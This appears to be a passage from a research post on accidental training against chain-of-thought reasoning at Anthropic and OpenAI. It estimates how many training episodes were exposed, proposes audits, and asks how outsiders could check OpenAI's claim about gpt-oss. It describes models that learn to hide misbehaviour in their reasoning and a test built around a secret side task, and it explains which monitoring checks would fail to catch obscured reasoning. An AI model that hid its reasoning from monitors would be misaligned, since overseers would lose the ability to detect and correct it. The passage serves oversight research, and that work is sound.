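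The reviewer estimated the effect by assuming that the pressure of a reward scales linearly. Under this assumption, if seeing the reasoning accounts for a ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, training on *N* trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as training on *N*/10,000 trajectories in which the reasoning determined the whole reward. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against this. The 50.2% figure in the disagreement test rests on a similar assumption, which also suggests that an outsider could have found little. If grading every trajectory with the reasoning visible gave 52% agreement on disputed cases, grading 1.5% of them that way would give 50.03%, and reaching a *z* of 4 would take about 44 million cases.

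Anthropic's errors affected more models. Redwood's review gives 8% of episodes (trajectories) for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 together. In its April risk update, however, Anthropic gave about 8% for Mythos Preview alone and said only that the same technical error had affected the other two. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes lower and more detailed estimates from the company's August 2026 report, where Anthropic wrote that it had found more sources of exposure after believing almost all of them were gone.

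Redwood Research's earlier post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argued that a person who read 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have noticed an error affecting 8% of episodes. The table applies the same check to the newer estimates, assuming the person recognizes every exposed chain of thought.

| Model | Affected share | Chance that 100 random inputs include no case |
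|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 82% |

The post also proposed a check that a developer can run at scale. The developer changes only the chain of thought in random trajectories and reruns the reward code. If the reward changes by more than it does between two runs on the same input, the reasoning is affecting the reward. This directly tests the link between the judge and the signal, and it requires the reward code but not the model.

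An outsider might get some evidence from where the error occurred. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic traced it to three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. A reader of the Redwood post suggested comparing the model's reasoning in these areas with its reasoning in software engineering. These areas differ from software engineering in many other ways, so a difference in reasoning would be only a hint unless earlier models lacked it.

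According to thezvi, Anthropic believes that the exposure substantially reduced Mythos Preview's monitorability, as measured by SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task. Anthropic did not find that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. Redwood's researchers suspected that other causes matter more. They pointed to training on a model's visible output, which can spill over into its reasoning, and to examples from earlier models whose reasoning already left things out.

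### What outsiders can check about gpt-oss

OpenAI has publicly made the opposite kind of claim, that a signal was absent. In August 2025 it released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company decided not to put "any direct optimization pressure on the CoT" of either model, because models punished for bad thoughts during training can learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving.

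The obvious test would be a log-ratio comparing the probability, before and after reinforcement learning, of reasoning passages that a grader might punish, such as a plan to break a rule. If training had punished such passages, they should have become less probable. The test requires a checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning, but the gpt-oss release contained only the finished version of each model. OpenAI also fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b to be harmful and kept them internal, but these would not have helped because they came after the finished model.

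Even with an earlier checkpoint, the weight change would be hard to interpret. OpenAI post-trained the models with most of their weights stored at about 4.25 bits each, compared with 16 in bf16, so rounding would hide many small changes. An outsider could try to rebuild a base model by fine-tuning gpt-oss on ordinary web text, but the result would not be the checkpoint OpenAI started from, and log-ratios computed from it would include the effects of the extra fine-tuning.

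An outsider can still read gpt-oss's reasoning. The model card warns that the chains of thought may contain invented content and language that does not reflect OpenAI's safety policies, and advises developers not to show them to users unfiltered. If gpt-oss often writes such passages, it is less likely that training put strong pressure on its reasoning to look acceptable. The passages would be little evidence against weak pressure, or against pressure on one rare kind of remark.

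*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The method is meant as an early warning of declining monitorability. It isn't designed to catch a model that tries to mislead the reader, and it doesn't measure whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. Anyone could run it on gpt-oss, but high scores would not show that training put no pressure on the chain of thought, since a grader that preferred tidy reasoning might raise both measures.

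Because the weights are open, an outsider could also measure how sensitive these tests are. A researcher would run reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-20b with a grader that punishes certain passages of reasoning, and repeat it with the grader active in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of episodes. Control runs would use a grader that can't see the reasoning. The experiment would show how much pressure it takes to change legibility, coverage or the rate of punished passages. It would not show how much pressure the released model had already received, because nobody outside OpenAI can measure the reasoning the model produced at the start of its training.

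The word "direct" also narrows the claim. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for o3, and used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. Examples of such reasoning would shape the chain of thought even if no grader scored it. Rewards for the final answer might also shape it, through the spillover that Redwood describes. Unusually careful reasoning about safety in gpt-oss would therefore not show that the claim was false.

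The claim could also be wrong without anyone at OpenAI knowing. Redwood's earlier post praised OpenAI for apparently not optimizing the chain of thought in training, but OpenAI's scan later found the exposed reasoning in its GPT-5.4 models. The review does not discuss gpt-oss. OpenAI could support the claim by running the same scan on the gpt-oss runs, or by letting an auditor read a random sample of what the graders received. If 100 random inputs contained no chains of thought, the auditor could be 95% confident that the affected share was below about 3%, which is twice the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such inputs.
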